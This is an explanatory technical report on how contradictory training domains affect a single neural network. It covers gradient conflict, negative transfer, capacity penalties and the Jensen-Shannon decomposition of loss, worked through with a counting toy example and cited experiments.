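# Contradictory domains in one neural network: gradient conflict, its cost, and how separate experts avoid it

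## What does it mean for two domains to contradict each other?

In machine learning, two domains contradict each other when they require different outputs for the same input. A domain is a source of training data that follows its own rule or distribution, such as a collection of French translations, a body of computer code, or the solved exercises of one textbook. Developers commonly train a single network, with one set of weights, on a mixture of many domains. If some of them contradict each other, the network can learn a compromise that fits none of them well. The main alternative is to keep separate experts, each of which handles only some of the inputs, and to send each input to the right one. Whether that helps depends on the kind of contradiction and on where the loss comes from.

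### Weights, loss and next-token prediction

A neural network is a function whose output for a given input depends on a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. The loss is a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (Jiao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the population risk, which is the average loss over everything a data source could produce, from the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the finite training sample. Training reduces the empirical risk, but the population risk is what matters once training is over.

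Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per weight, and each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. Training takes thousands or millions of steps. Each step computes the gradient on a small batch of examples and moves every weight a short distance against its slope. When a batch mixes several domains, its gradient is a weighted average of the domains' gradients.

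Language models learn by predicting the next token, a unit of text such as a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss at that position, measured in nats, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.693 for a probability of 1/2, and 4.605 for a probability of 1/100.

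### Entropy, cross-entropy and KL divergence

Suppose that after a certain phrase the next word is "tea" three times in four and "coffee" one time in four. The best forecast from the phrase alone assigns those probabilities. Its average loss is 0.75 × 0.288 + 0.25 × 1.386 = 0.562 nats, which is the entropy of the distribution, H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x). This loss remains because the phrase does not determine the next word.

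Cross-entropy is the average loss of a forecast q on data that follow p, or −Σ p(x) ln q(x). A forecast of half and half costs 0.693 nats here. The excess over the entropy, 0.131 nats, is the KL divergence from p to q, so that

cross-entropy = entropy + KL divergence.

The KL divergence is zero only when the forecast matches the data exactly, and it grows quickly when the forecast is overconfident. A forecast of 99% tea has a cross-entropy of 1.159 nats, more than twice the entropy, even though tea is the likelier word. So when nothing in the input distinguishes two possible outputs, spreading the probability over both gives a lower loss on average than putting nearly all of it on one.

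### The counting example

*A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2026) describes a minimal toy task with two contradictory domains, which this report uses as its running example. There are 100 tokens, numbered 0 to 99 and arranged in a circle, so that 0 comes after 99. Each sequence has ten tokens, and the first is chosen uniformly at random. Each later token is the previous one plus 1 in domain A, or minus 1 in domain B. Starting from 41, domain A produces 41, 42, 43 and so on up to 50, while domain B produces 41, 40, 39 and so on down to 32.

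Each domain alone is trivial to predict after the first token, because it contains only 100 different sequences, one per starting point. When the domains are combined, the correct output for the input "41" is 42 in one domain and 40 in the other.

The input, however, consists of all the tokens so far, so from the third token onwards it shows which rule applies. After "41, 42", the sequence can only be counting up. The domains in this example therefore contradict each other only at the second token, and not at the eight positions after it. If the network's output depended on the latest token alone, they would contradict each other at all nine positions.

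### Three situations that are easy to confuse

The word "conflict" covers situations that need quite different remedies. The hardest is a contradiction without a cue, meaning that nothing in the input shows which domain's rule applies. For example, one collection of mathematics problems gives an answer as 3/4 and another gives 0.75. Both are right, and nothing in the problem indicates which form to use. In *The Free-Recipe Limit*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted such cases in public collections that developers pool for training. Between two collections from one curator, they found 1,284 among 65,456 shared problems, about 2%, because one production process computes answers in Python and prints decimals while the other writes fractions. Between two independently labelled collections, they found 9 in 92,359. Within a single collection, errors were much more common than differences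 in convention. Among 42,535 duplicate problems, 3,153 had answers with different values and 161 had the same value in different forms.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reports that small language models trained on two consistent but contradictory rules without a cue mostly stayed near the mixture in their training data. Krestnikov trained the models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, with no mark to tell them apart. When the wrong solutions all followed one consistent false rule, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8% of the probability that the two shared, at four model sizes from 3.5 million to 86 million weights. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall from an even split to the false solutions being slightly shorter. With a different consistent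 false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation, the correct solution got 55.6% at the largest size. When the errors were random, the largest model put 59% on the correct solution, and the smaller ones showed no preference for it.

In a contradiction with a cue, the inputs look the same except for the cue, which shows which output is needed. For example, the same English sentence needs a French output in one training pair and a German output in another. *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) added an artificial token at the start of the sentence to name the target language, and *MultiSlav* (2025), a set of translation models for Slavic languages, still does this. An instruction such as "translate into German" does the same job. With the cue included, the two inputs are different, so a network can in principle learn both mappings without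 compromise.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of a cue. They split a set of problems into halves, wrote the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on the halves either shuffled together or one after the other. Changing the schedule shifted the share of correct answers in one convention by 0.27. In an artificial version, where half the answers were one too high, the shift was 0.44. Writing the convention into the input cut the shift to less than 0.001. These conflicts were constructed. A test on naturally occurring disagreements gave no usable result because the scoring program treated 3/4 and 0.75 as equal.

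Code and prose compete for the same finite set of weights, so training on one can interfere with the other, but they rarely contradict each other. A Python function and an encyclopaedia article rarely begin alike, so almost no input requires a different output in each domain. Differences between domains don't necessarily do damage. When Chen and colleagues mixed algebra with physics, the training schedule changed accuracy by about 0.01, half their noise threshold, compared with 0.10 for numerals and words. They conclude that "Heterogeneity is not disagreement". Their measure is indirect because it captures sensitivity to the order of training, and it doesn't show whether a model trained on one subject alone would have scored higher.

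### Negative transfer and the capacity penalty

That last comparison, together against alone, has a name. Negative transfer occurs when a network learns a domain worse together with others than it would have learned it alone. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, describe it as a long-standing problem wherever developers reuse data from one domain to help with another. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing and Avoiding Negative Transfer*, gave it a formal definition. Run the same learning algorithm twice, once on the target domain's data T plus the other domain's data S, and once on T only. Negative transfer has occurred if

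risk on the target after training on S and T > risk on the target after training on T only,

and the difference between the two sides is the negative transfer gap. The algorithm must stay the same, or the comparison would mix the effect of the extra data with a difference between methods. The result also depends on how much target data there is. With none, the baseline is so weak that almost any other data will help, while with plenty even a slightly different source can hurt.

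In joint training, we apply the test to each domain separately, because an average across domains can hide a loss in one of them. *Teacher-guided multi-task learning for integrated plasma monitoring on EAST* (2026), a study of four monitoring tasks in a fusion experiment, counts it as negative transfer when a joint model scores lower on any task than a model trained on that task alone. Each of the ten best conventional joint models scored below this baseline on one task and above it on another.

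Negative transfer is a symptom and does not identify its cause. The capacity penalty is one possible cause: the loss that a single network of limited size adds, beyond unavoidable uncertainty, because its weights must serve several domains. Multilingual models offer the best-measured case. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, ran 774 training experiments and fitted the loss on each language as

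L = L∞ + A·K^φ / N^α + B·K^ψ / D^β,

where K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is a floor that no amount of scaling removes, and the other letters are fitted constants. The fit gave φ = 0.11, so that quadrupling the number of languages in a network of fixed size raises the capacity term by about 16%. It also gave ψ = −0.04, a small saving in data, because languages help one another as well as compete. To serve four times as many languages with no loss on any of them, a developer needs about 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the training tokens in total, which is 32% fewer tokens for each language. This is a mild penalty, and a larger network can absorb it.

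### Three sources of loss

The multilingual formula extends one from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which models the loss of a language model with N weights and D training tokens as E + A/N^α + B/D^β. E is the entropy of the text. The second term is present because even a perfectly trained network of finite size falls short of the ideal predictor, and the third because training stops after finitely many steps on a finite sample. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) applies the same split to diffusion language models, a newer type. For contradictory domains, the three terms correspond to unavoidable uncertainty, limited capacity, and training that fails to find a good solution.

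Unavoidable uncertainty is the part of the loss that remains even for an ideal predictor with the same input. In the counting example, it comes from the random first token, which is unrelated to any contradiction, and from the direction of counting at the second token. A larger network or longer training does not reduce it, and neither do separate experts if whatever chooses between them has only the same input. Competition for weights never adds to it, but a contradiction does unless a cue fully settles which rule applies.

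Limited capacity means that no setting of the available weights is good enough for all the domains at once. Jiao and colleagues call this the approximation error, which is the gap between the best network of a given size and the best predictor of any kind. Enlarging the network reduces this error.

The remaining possibility is that a good setting exists but training did not reach it. Jiao and colleagues divide this failure into statistical error, which occurs when a finite sample misrepresents the population, and optimisation error, which occurs when the algorithm stops short of the best fit to the sample. The counting example has only 200 possible sequences, so a shortage of data can hardly matter there, and a training failure would have to be an optimisation error. The fusion study shows that training can be at fault in practice. When its researchers changed the training method so that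 teacher models guided the joint model, all ten of the best models beat the single-task baselines on all four tasks, so the earlier damage was avoidable.

Chen and colleagues arrive at a similar division by imagining a student with two textbooks. The order of reading makes no difference if the books never disagree, the student has room to remember both, and the student rereads them until nothing changes. Their 761 fine-tuning runs deliberately broke each condition. Contradictory data produced a systematic effect. With limited training, the largest effect of order reversed sign when they repeated the runs. An apparent effect of limited capacity disappeared once they matched the amounts of data. These results concern one kind of fine-tuning, on competition mathematics, and do not show that limited capacity is harmless elsewhere.

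A high loss on a mixture of domains can come from any of the three sources. Nobody knows the exact entropy of natural text, so researchers estimate it from fitted curves. In the counting example, we know both rules, so we can calculate the unavoidable part of the loss and attribute the rest to capacity or training.

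## How do contradictory rules pull one set of weights apart?

In the counting example, we can calculate by hand how each domain pulls on the network at any stage of training. Suppose a predictor uses only the latest token, so after 41 it has no information about whether 42 (domain A) or 40 (domain B) comes next. Any network is in this position when it predicts the second token of a sequence, and so is a network predicting later tokens if it has not yet learned to use earlier ones.

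Language models appear to pass through such a stage. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared simple word counts with the predictions of more than 1,400 snapshots of models in training, which had between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The predictions first correlated most strongly with how common each word is, then with how often it follows the one word before it, and later with counts over longer stretches of text. In the counting data every token is equally common, so the counterpart of the earliest stage is a probability of 0.01 on each token. Only 40 and 42 follow 41, equally often, so the next stage is an even split between them, which would last until the network learns to use the previous two tokens.

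Small experiments show a similar delay. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers* (2026), a network had to learn that every plus sign is followed by the most recent even number. Its loss fell steeply over the first 2,000 steps, but its error rate on the rule stayed roughly flat for about 7,500 steps. During that time, it learned the overall token probabilities and how to recognise the plus sign. In *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (2024), transformers had to infer a function from examples in the input. While their loss was on a plateau, their output closely matched that of the best predictor that ignores the examples.

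### The gradient on the output scores

A network's last layer gives each token i a score z_i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j).

If the correct next token is y, the loss is −ln p_y, which equals ln Σ_j e^(z_j) − z_y. The slope of this loss with respect to z_i is p_i, minus 1 if i is the correct token. The whole gradient on the scores is therefore

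p − e_y,

where e_y is the one-hot target, a list with a 1 for the correct token and 0 everywhere else. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats this gap between prediction and target as the force that drives training. The same expression appears in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026), an analysis of networks that learn modular addition.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so training on domain A raises the score of 42 and lowers every other score in proportion to its current probability, including the score of 40. Training on domain B raises the score of 40 and lowers the rest, including the score of 42.

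Cosine similarity measures how closely two gradients agree in direction. It is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching entries) divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define two gradients as conflicting when their cosine similarity is negative.

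### The conflict grows during training

Suppose the untrained network gives all 100 tokens a probability of 0.01. Domain A's gradient is then −0.99 at 42 and 0.01 at each of the other 99 tokens, and domain B's is the same with 40 in place of 42. Their inner product is 2 × (−0.99 × 0.01) + 98 × 0.01² = −0.01. Each gradient's squared length is 0.99² + 99 × 0.01² = 0.99. The cosine of the angle between them is −0.01/0.99, or about −0.01, so the gradients are almost perpendicular.

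Later in training, suppose 40 and 42 each have probability 0.25 and the other 98 tokens share the remaining half, at about 0.0051 each. The inner product of the two domains' gradients is now 2 × (−0.75 × 0.25) + 98 × 0.0051² = −0.372, each gradient's squared length is 0.628, and the cosine is −0.59. When 40 and 42 each reach 0.5, domain A's gradient is −0.5 at 42 and +0.5 at 40, domain B's is the reverse, and the cosine is −1.

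| Probability of each candidate | Cosine | Length of each domain's gradient | Length of their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.995 | 0.700 |
| 0.10 | −0.21 | 0.909 | 0.571 |
| 0.25 | −0.59 | 0.792 | 0.357 |
| 0.40 | −0.92 | 0.721 | 0.143 |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.707 | 0 |

The cosine falls because each gradient is the sum of a shared part and an opposed part. The shared part is the average in the last column: both domains want lower scores for the 98 tokens that neither of them uses here. The opposed part raises 42 at the expense of 40 in domain A and does the reverse in domain B. Its length is 0.707 at every stage, so the disagreement is present in full from the first step. Only the shared part changes, and it shrinks to nothing as the network learns it. In terms of the two lengths,

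cosine = (shared² − opposed²) / (shared² + opposed²).

The conflict, as measured by the cosine, is almost absent at first and grows as the network learns what the domains have in common. A cosine near zero early in training is therefore poor evidence that two domains are compatible. The agreement also fades quickly. If training adjusts the scores directly, subtracting the average gradient at each step, both candidates pass a probability of 0.25 on the tenth step, then need about 100 more steps to reach 0.49.

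Cortes and colleagues state that for any token the gradients from A and B are "directly opposed". For a predictor whose only input is the latest token, the opposed part of the gradients fits this description throughout training, but the whole gradients fit it only at the end. The claim is also too strong for the transformers in their experiment, which had access to earlier tokens.

The timing of conflicts varies on less artificial data. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi, 2023) reports that conflicts often increased towards the end of training. *Proactive Gradient Conflict Mitigation in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) reports a slight rise, from 36.0% over all epochs to 39.9% over the last half. But *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) reports the strongest conflicts at the start. *PiKE* (2025) reports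 that conflicts are rare in large language models.

### Where training stops

With equal data from the two domains, each step follows the average of their gradients. This average is p minus an even split between 40 and 42, so it is zero when each candidate has a probability of 0.5, and training stops there. Domain A alone would still raise the score of 42, and domain B alone that of 40, but the two pulls cancel. (With finite scores, softmax only approaches an exact even split, because every other token keeps a tiny probability.)

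The resting point is stable. If the probability of 42 drifts up to 0.6, the average gradient on its score is +0.1, so the next step lowers that score. The resting point depends on the data mixture. With 70% of the data from domain A, training settles at 0.7 for 42 and 0.3 for 40.

The cancellation is not to blame for the result. Yu and colleagues point out that conflicting gradients "are not detrimental on their own", because their average is still the right direction for lowering the joint loss. In the counting example, following that average leads to the best prediction possible from the latest token alone, with a loss of 0.693 nats.

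Gradients can also cancel when a better solution is possible. *GRAIN* (2026) reports opposing gradients from different groups of examples in regression, classification and text generation. The same model on the same data could train normally or have gradients that kept cancelling, depending only on its random starting weights. A small average gradient alone therefore doesn't show whether the network has reached an unavoidable compromise or is stuck.

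The compromise depends on the loss. Cross-entropy leaves probability on both candidates, so the network still represents two valid answers. *Residual-Informed Learning of Solutions to Algebraic Loops* (2025) proves that a network that outputs a single number and minimises squared error settles on the average of its targets. For the input 41, with 42 and 40 as targets, it would output 41, which is wrong in both domains.

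### Every split is Pareto-stationary

The even split is special only because the data are equal. The general concept is a Pareto-stationary point, a setting of the weights from which no small change lowers one domain's loss without raising another's. For two domains with gradients g_A and g_B, *Deconstructing Multi-Task Active Learning* (2026) gives the condition that some α between 0 and 1 satisfies

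α g_A + (1 − α) g_B = 0.

Suppose the predictor gives 42 a probability of q and 40 a probability of 1 − q. At these two tokens, domain A's gradient is (−(1 − q), 1 − q) and domain B's is (q, −q). Setting α = q makes the weighted sum zero, so every split satisfies the condition. At 0.7 and 0.3, for example, the gradients are (−0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, −0.7), and weights of 0.7 and 0.3 cancel them. The cosine between the gradients is −1 at every split except the two extremes, where the predictor fits one domain perfectly and that domain's gradient is zero.

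A prediction that leaves probability on any other token fails the condition. If token 7 has a probability of 0.01, both gradients have an entry of +0.01 there, so any weighted average of them does too. *MultiBalance* (2024) explains that, in general, a single update from such a point can lower all the losses at once. One step of the kind described above, taken from the uniform start, lowers each domain's loss from 4.605 to 4.118 nats. Both losses can therefore fall together until the predictor puts all its probability on 40 and 42. After that, any update that lowers one domain's loss raises the other's.

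Pareto stationarity is a local property. *Quantifying Task Priority for Multi-Task Optimization* (2024) notes that it is necessary but not sufficient for Pareto optimality. A setting is Pareto optimal if no other setting anywhere is better for one domain without being worse for another. For a single input, the splits are also Pareto optimal, because the probabilities of 40 and 42 cannot add up to more than 1.

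However, the split has to be the same for all 100 possible inputs. A predictor that puts probability 0.9 on counting up after half of the tokens and 0.9 on counting down after the other half gives each domain an average loss of 1.204 nats, compared with 0.693 nats for an even split after every token.

### From scores to weights

Training adjusts weights, and the scores only follow. Just before the last layer, the network has condensed its input into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. The last layer multiplies h by a table of output weights W to obtain the scores. The gradient on W is the error p − e_y multiplied by h, entry by entry. Ren shows that the inner product of two such gradients is the inner product of the errors times the inner product of the hidden vectors. The lengths multiply in the same way, so

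cosine on the output weights = cosine of the errors × cosine of the hidden vectors.

If the predictor's only input is 41, it computes the same hidden vector in both domains. The second factor is then 1, so the values −0.01, −0.59 and −1 also apply to the output weights. In earlier layers the cosine also depends on W, so the intermediate values can differ. The final value is still −1, because exactly opposite errors on the same input produce exactly opposite gradients on all the weights.

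When the network sees two tokens, its hidden vectors for "40, 41" from domain A and "42, 41" from domain B can differ, even though the latest token is the same. The correct outputs are still 42 and 40. If the cosine between the hidden vectors is 0.5, a conflict of −0.59 in the output weights shrinks to about −0.30. If the vectors are perpendicular, that conflict disappears.

Training then no longer settles at the even split, because the two gradients on the output weights don't cancel. Their sum is domain A's error multiplied by the difference between the hidden vectors. Training can use that difference to raise the probability of 42 after one input and 40 after the other, which lowers both losses.

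Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, observed a comparable situation in small transformers. The task was to decide whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even. In some training examples the largest number alone gave the right answer, and in the rest it gave the wrong one. These two groups of examples contradict each other for a network that uses only the largest number, but not for one that adds all five. The lowest cosine between the two groups' gradients averaged between −0.98 and −1 in all six configurations they tabulated, and it usually occurred early in training.

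The calculation above suggests why the opposition came so early. With V possible outputs, the cosine between two errors at a uniform start is −1/(V − 1), which is about −0.01 for 100 outputs but −1 for two. When the only outputs are yes and no, there is no third option that both groups can learn to rule out first.

The outcome depended on the network. In one-layer networks with a single attention head (the component that combines information from different positions), trained with the shortcut right in 90% of examples, the final cosine averaged −0.98 and none of the 30 runs learned to add. With two layers and two heads, 23 of 30 runs learned the true rule at some point. Their final cosine averaged 0.10, against −0.65 in the other seven. These are correlations, and one configuration doesn't fit the pattern. When the shortcut was right in exactly half of the examples, the conflict faded in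 28 of 30 two-layer, two-head runs, but none learned the rule.

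## How much entropy and divergence does the contradiction add?

A predictor that splits its probability evenly between 42 and 40 has a loss of 0.693 nats, while a specialist that knows the domain has zero loss. An identity from information theory divides such excess loss into a part that depends on the predictor and a part that depends only on the domains.

### The Jensen-Shannon identity

Let λ_k be the share of the data that comes from domain k, p_k the distribution of that domain's outputs, and q the model's prediction. The mixture of all the domains is p_λ = Σ_k λ_k p_k. For any output x,

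ln(p_k(x)/q(x)) = ln(p_k(x)/p_λ(x)) + ln(p_λ(x)/q(x)).

Averaging the left side over domain k's outputs gives the KL divergence from p_k to q. Now average over the domains as well, with weights λ_k. The first term on the right becomes the average KL divergence from each domain to the mixture, which is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). The logarithm in the second term is the same for every domain, so its average depends only on the mixture, and it becomes the KL divergence from p_λ to q. The result is

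Σ_k λ_k KL(p_k ‖ q) = KL(p_λ ‖ q) + JSD.

*Strongly Convex Divergences* (2020) states it as the "compensation identity". Cortes and colleagues use it to compare single networks with separate experts and call its last term "interference".

The left side is the average excess over perfect specialists, one for each domain. KL(p_λ ‖ q) measures how badly the model fits the mixture, and a large enough network with good enough training can bring it close to zero. The JSD doesn't contain q at all, so no change to the network's size, weights or training affects it. (Nor does putting separate experts behind a gate, if the system still outputs one probability distribution.)

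The JSD also has a form in terms of entropy, which *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) derives step by step:

JSD = H(p_λ) − Σ_k λ_k H(p_k).

It is the amount by which the mixture's entropy exceeds the average entropy of the domains. Adding the domains' own entropies to both sides of the identity gives the whole loss:

average loss = Σ_k λ_k H(p_k) + JSD + KL(p_λ ‖ q).

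The first two terms make up the unavoidable uncertainty. Limited capacity and imperfect training can only contribute to the third.

### The ceiling on the divergence

The JSD has a ceiling that depends only on the mixing weights. The mixture includes domain k with weight λ_k, so p_λ(x) is at least λ_k p_k(x), and the ratio p_k(x)/p_λ(x) is at most 1/λ_k. The KL divergence from domain k to the mixture is therefore at most ln(1/λ_k). Averaging over the domains gives

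JSD ≤ Σ_k λ_k ln(1/λ_k) = H(λ),

the entropy of the mixing weights. With two equal domains the ceiling is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, and with ten it is ln 10, or 2.303. The JSD reaches the ceiling when the domains have no outputs in common, a case that *An information identity reveals the geometry of deviation events* (2026) works out in a more general setting.

The JSD is lower when the domains' outputs overlap. Cortes and colleagues write it as H(λ) − H(K|X), where H(K|X) is the uncertainty about the domain that remains after seeing the output. They ran variants of the counting task in which part of domain A counts down, like domain B. If half of A counts down and the two domains are equally common, a quarter of all sequences count up and three quarters count down, so the direction has an entropy of 0.562 nats. Within domain A the entropy is 0.693, and within domain B it is 0, for an average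 of 0.347. The JSD is the difference between the overall entropy and this average, 0.216. If three quarters of A counts down, the JSD falls to 0.096.

### Nine decisions or one

In the identity, p_k can be a distribution over the next token after a given input or over whole sequences. For the next token, each domain's weight must be the probability of that domain given the input. *MixMin* (2025) shows that the best prediction for a mixture is a weighted average of the domains' best predictions, where domain k's weight is proportional to λ_k times the probability that domain k produces the input. If all the domains are equally likely to produce the input, the weights are the λ_k.

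A predictor that sees only the latest token gets no evidence about the direction. Token 41, for example, is equally common in both domains at every point in the sequence. The best prediction puts probability λ on one neighbour and 1 − λ on the other, so the average loss is H(λ) at each of the nine steps after the first token.

A predictor that uses the history has the same loss at the first of those steps. After "41, 42", it gives domain B zero weight, so its loss is zero on the remaining eight steps.

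| Mix of the two domains | Loss per step, latest token only | Total over nine steps | Total with history | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.693 | 6.24 | 0.693 | 5.55 |
| 30/70 | 0.611 | 5.50 | 0.611 | 4.89 |
| 10/90 | 0.325 | 2.93 | 0.325 | 2.60 |

The random first token adds ln 100, or 4.605 nats, in every case. At an even mix, eight ninths of the loss after the first token comes from ignoring the history.

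The identity divides the excess over whole sequences in the same way. The two domains have no ten-token sequence in common, so their JSD is exactly H(λ), or 0.693 nats at an even mix. The predictor that ignores the history has an average excess of 6.24 nats, so the other 5.55 nats are KL(p_λ ‖ q). A direct calculation confirms this. Each of the 200 valid sequences has a probability of 1/200 in the mixture but only (1/100) × (1/2)⁹ under the predictor, a ratio of 256, and ln 256 is 5.55. The rest of the predictor's probability goes to sequences that change direction, such as "41, 42, 41", which neither domain ever produces.

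The ceiling of H(λ) applies to a whole sequence, however long it is, which limits how much "interference" can explain. In the counting task at an even mix, the ceiling is 0.077 nats per prediction over nine predictions. Cortes and colleagues argue that a single network fails whenever its domains are sufficiently distinct, even if each is trivial to learn alone. But in their experiment on real text, which used three sources and sequences of 128 tokens, the ceiling with equal weights is ln 3, or 1.099 nats per sequence, which is less than 0.009 per token. Any larger disadvantage for the single network must come from a poor fit to the mixture.

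Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on that poor fit:

KL(p_λ ‖ q) ≥ Σ_k λ_k ε_k − JSD,

where ε_k is the smallest KL divergence from domain k that the chosen type of network can achieve. The bound is correct, but it is empty in the case that matters here. If the network can learn each counting rule almost perfectly, both ε_k are close to zero and the right side is about −0.693. A KL divergence is never negative anyway, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single network that fits the mixture perfectly.

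### When the history reveals the domain gradually

One extra token reveals the direction of counting, but most evidence is less decisive. Suppose each sequence consists of flips of one coin, which is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 20% of the time or one that lands heads 80% of the time. The best predictor that doesn't know which coin it is has an average loss 0.193 nats higher than one that does on the first flip, and 0.126 nats higher on the second. This excess loss keeps shrinking, and its total over any number of flips stays below 0.693 nats, the limit for two equally likely domains. Gradual evidence spreads the excess loss over more tokens without raising that limit.

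Trained transformers can come very close to this ideal. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained one two-layer model on exactly these two coins and another on coins with every possible bias. Over 256 predictions on sequences from the two coins, the first model's total loss was 1.589 nats lower than the second's (converted from bits), compared with a difference of 1.587 nats between the corresponding ideal predictors. They also trained models on an equal mixture of three families of random sequences that shared the same 64 symbols, with no label identifying the family. After four tokens, the loss of four-layer models was within 0.004 nats of the ideal.

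*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) analysed documents that each have one of D topics, where a topic is a fixed distribution from which the document's tokens are drawn independently. The probability that an ideal predictor gives to a wrong topic falls exponentially with the number of tokens read, so the number it needs to identify the right topic grows only with the logarithm of D. With 32 topics and a vocabulary of 64, a one-layer transformer matched the ideal predictor on new documents from the same topics.

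That predictor must first learn the topics. Cagnetta and Christensen derive an excess per token of about D(K − 1)/(2NT) for the best possible learner, where K is the vocabulary size and NT the number of training tokens. The numerator is the number of free parameters in the topics, so with 100 training tokens per parameter the excess is 0.005 nats. With 8,192 topics, their transformer instead estimated each document's word frequencies from the words so far, as if every topic were new. This extra loss is part of KL(p_λ ‖ q), and more training data would reduce it.

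### When the test mix differs from the training mix

So far the test data have had the same mix as the training data. Suppose instead that a predictor restricted to the latest token learns from data that are 90% domain A and is then tested on a different mix. It still assigns probability 0.9 to counting up and 0.1 to counting down, so its loss per step is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 nats when the sequence counts up and −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats when it counts down.

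| Share of A in training | Loss on A | Loss on B | Test data 90% A | Test data 50% A | Test data 10% A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.441 | 0.780 | 1.119 |
| 90% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 1.204 | 2.083 |

The average loss is the entropy of the test mix plus the KL divergence from the test mix to the training mix. On an even test mix, the model from the last row has a loss of 1.204 nats, of which 0.693 is the entropy and 0.511 is the KL divergence.

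Of all fixed splits, the even split has the lowest loss on its worse domain. Any other split puts less than half of the probability on one of the rules, so its loss on that rule is above 0.693. Cortes and colleagues prove more generally that when fixed weights combine separate experts whose domains don't overlap, the KL divergence on the worst domain is at least ln Σ_k e^(ε_k), where ε_k is now the error of expert k. For two perfect experts, this bound is ln 2, or about 0.693.

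A predictor that uses the history and initially assigns a 90% probability to domain A has a loss of 2.303 nats only once in a sequence that counts down, when the countdown begins. The predictor without history has that loss at all nine steps, for a total of 20.7 nats per sequence.

### Why the best achievable loss is always concave

Cortes and colleagues trained a separate network for each of several mixes, tested each on its own mix, and plotted the losses. The curve, which they call "distinctly concave", is higher in the middle than at the ends. They take this shape as a sign of destructive interference, but a curve of best achievable losses has to be concave for any domains and any models.

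Let L_A(q) and L_B(q) be the losses of model q on the two domains. On test data with a share λ of domain A, its loss is

R(q, λ) = λ L_A(q) + (1 − λ) L_B(q).

For a fixed model this is a straight line in λ. Let V(λ) be the lowest loss that any model in some class achieves at λ. The class can be all transformers of one size, all gated systems or anything else. Take two mixes λ₁ and λ₂, and a mix λ = tλ₁ + (1 − t)λ₂ between them. For every model q in the class,

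R(q, λ) = t R(q, λ₁) + (1 − t) R(q, λ₂) ≥ t V(λ₁) + (1 − t) V(λ₂).

Since this holds for every q, it also holds for the lowest value of the left side, so V(λ) ≥ t V(λ₁) + (1 − t) V(λ₂), which means V is concave.

The proof doesn't depend on cross-entropy, neural networks or contradictory rules. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* gives the same argument for decisions in general, and *Generalised Pinsker Inequalities* (2009) gives it for a loss that only counts errors. Concavity only guarantees that a mixture is at least as hard to predict as its parts are on average. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) overstates this when it concludes that a mixture is harder to predict than either of its parts. In the variant where half of domain A counts down, for example, the mixture's direction has an entropy of 0.562 nats,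 which is lower than domain A's 0.693.

At each end of the curve, the network serves one domain. The height of the curve above a straight line between these ends is the average extra loss of the best joint model over the best single-domain models in the same class. It is zero only if one model is the best for both domains, so a hump shows that the domains differ in a way that adds loss. Whether that loss was avoidable can't be determined from the shape. The ideal curve is H(λ) per prediction with only the latest token and H(λ)/9 with the whole history. Both curves are concave and have the same shape, but the first peaks at 0.693 nats and the second at 0.077. With the whole history, a peak well above 0.077 would suggest limited capacity or poor training.

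Measured curves also differ from V(λ), because a trained network may not be the best in its class. A measured curve can even dip below the straight line. This happens only if a network trained on both domains does better on one of them than the network trained on that domain alone, which means the single-domain network was not the best available.

### Do real transformers settle at the mixture?

The calculations so far describe ideal predictors. Krestnikov's experiments come close to directly testing whether trained transformers behave like them when a contradiction has no cue. They use problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, every wrong solution to a given type of problem follows the same false rule, such as a(b + c) = ab + c. The ideal predictor then gives half of the probability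 to each solution, which adds 0.693 nats per problem to the loss from any other uncertainty.

Krestnikov trained transformers of four sizes, four times each, and measured the aggregate share:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ_i P(false_i)).

The sum covers every wrong solution the program generating the errors could have produced for that problem. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%.

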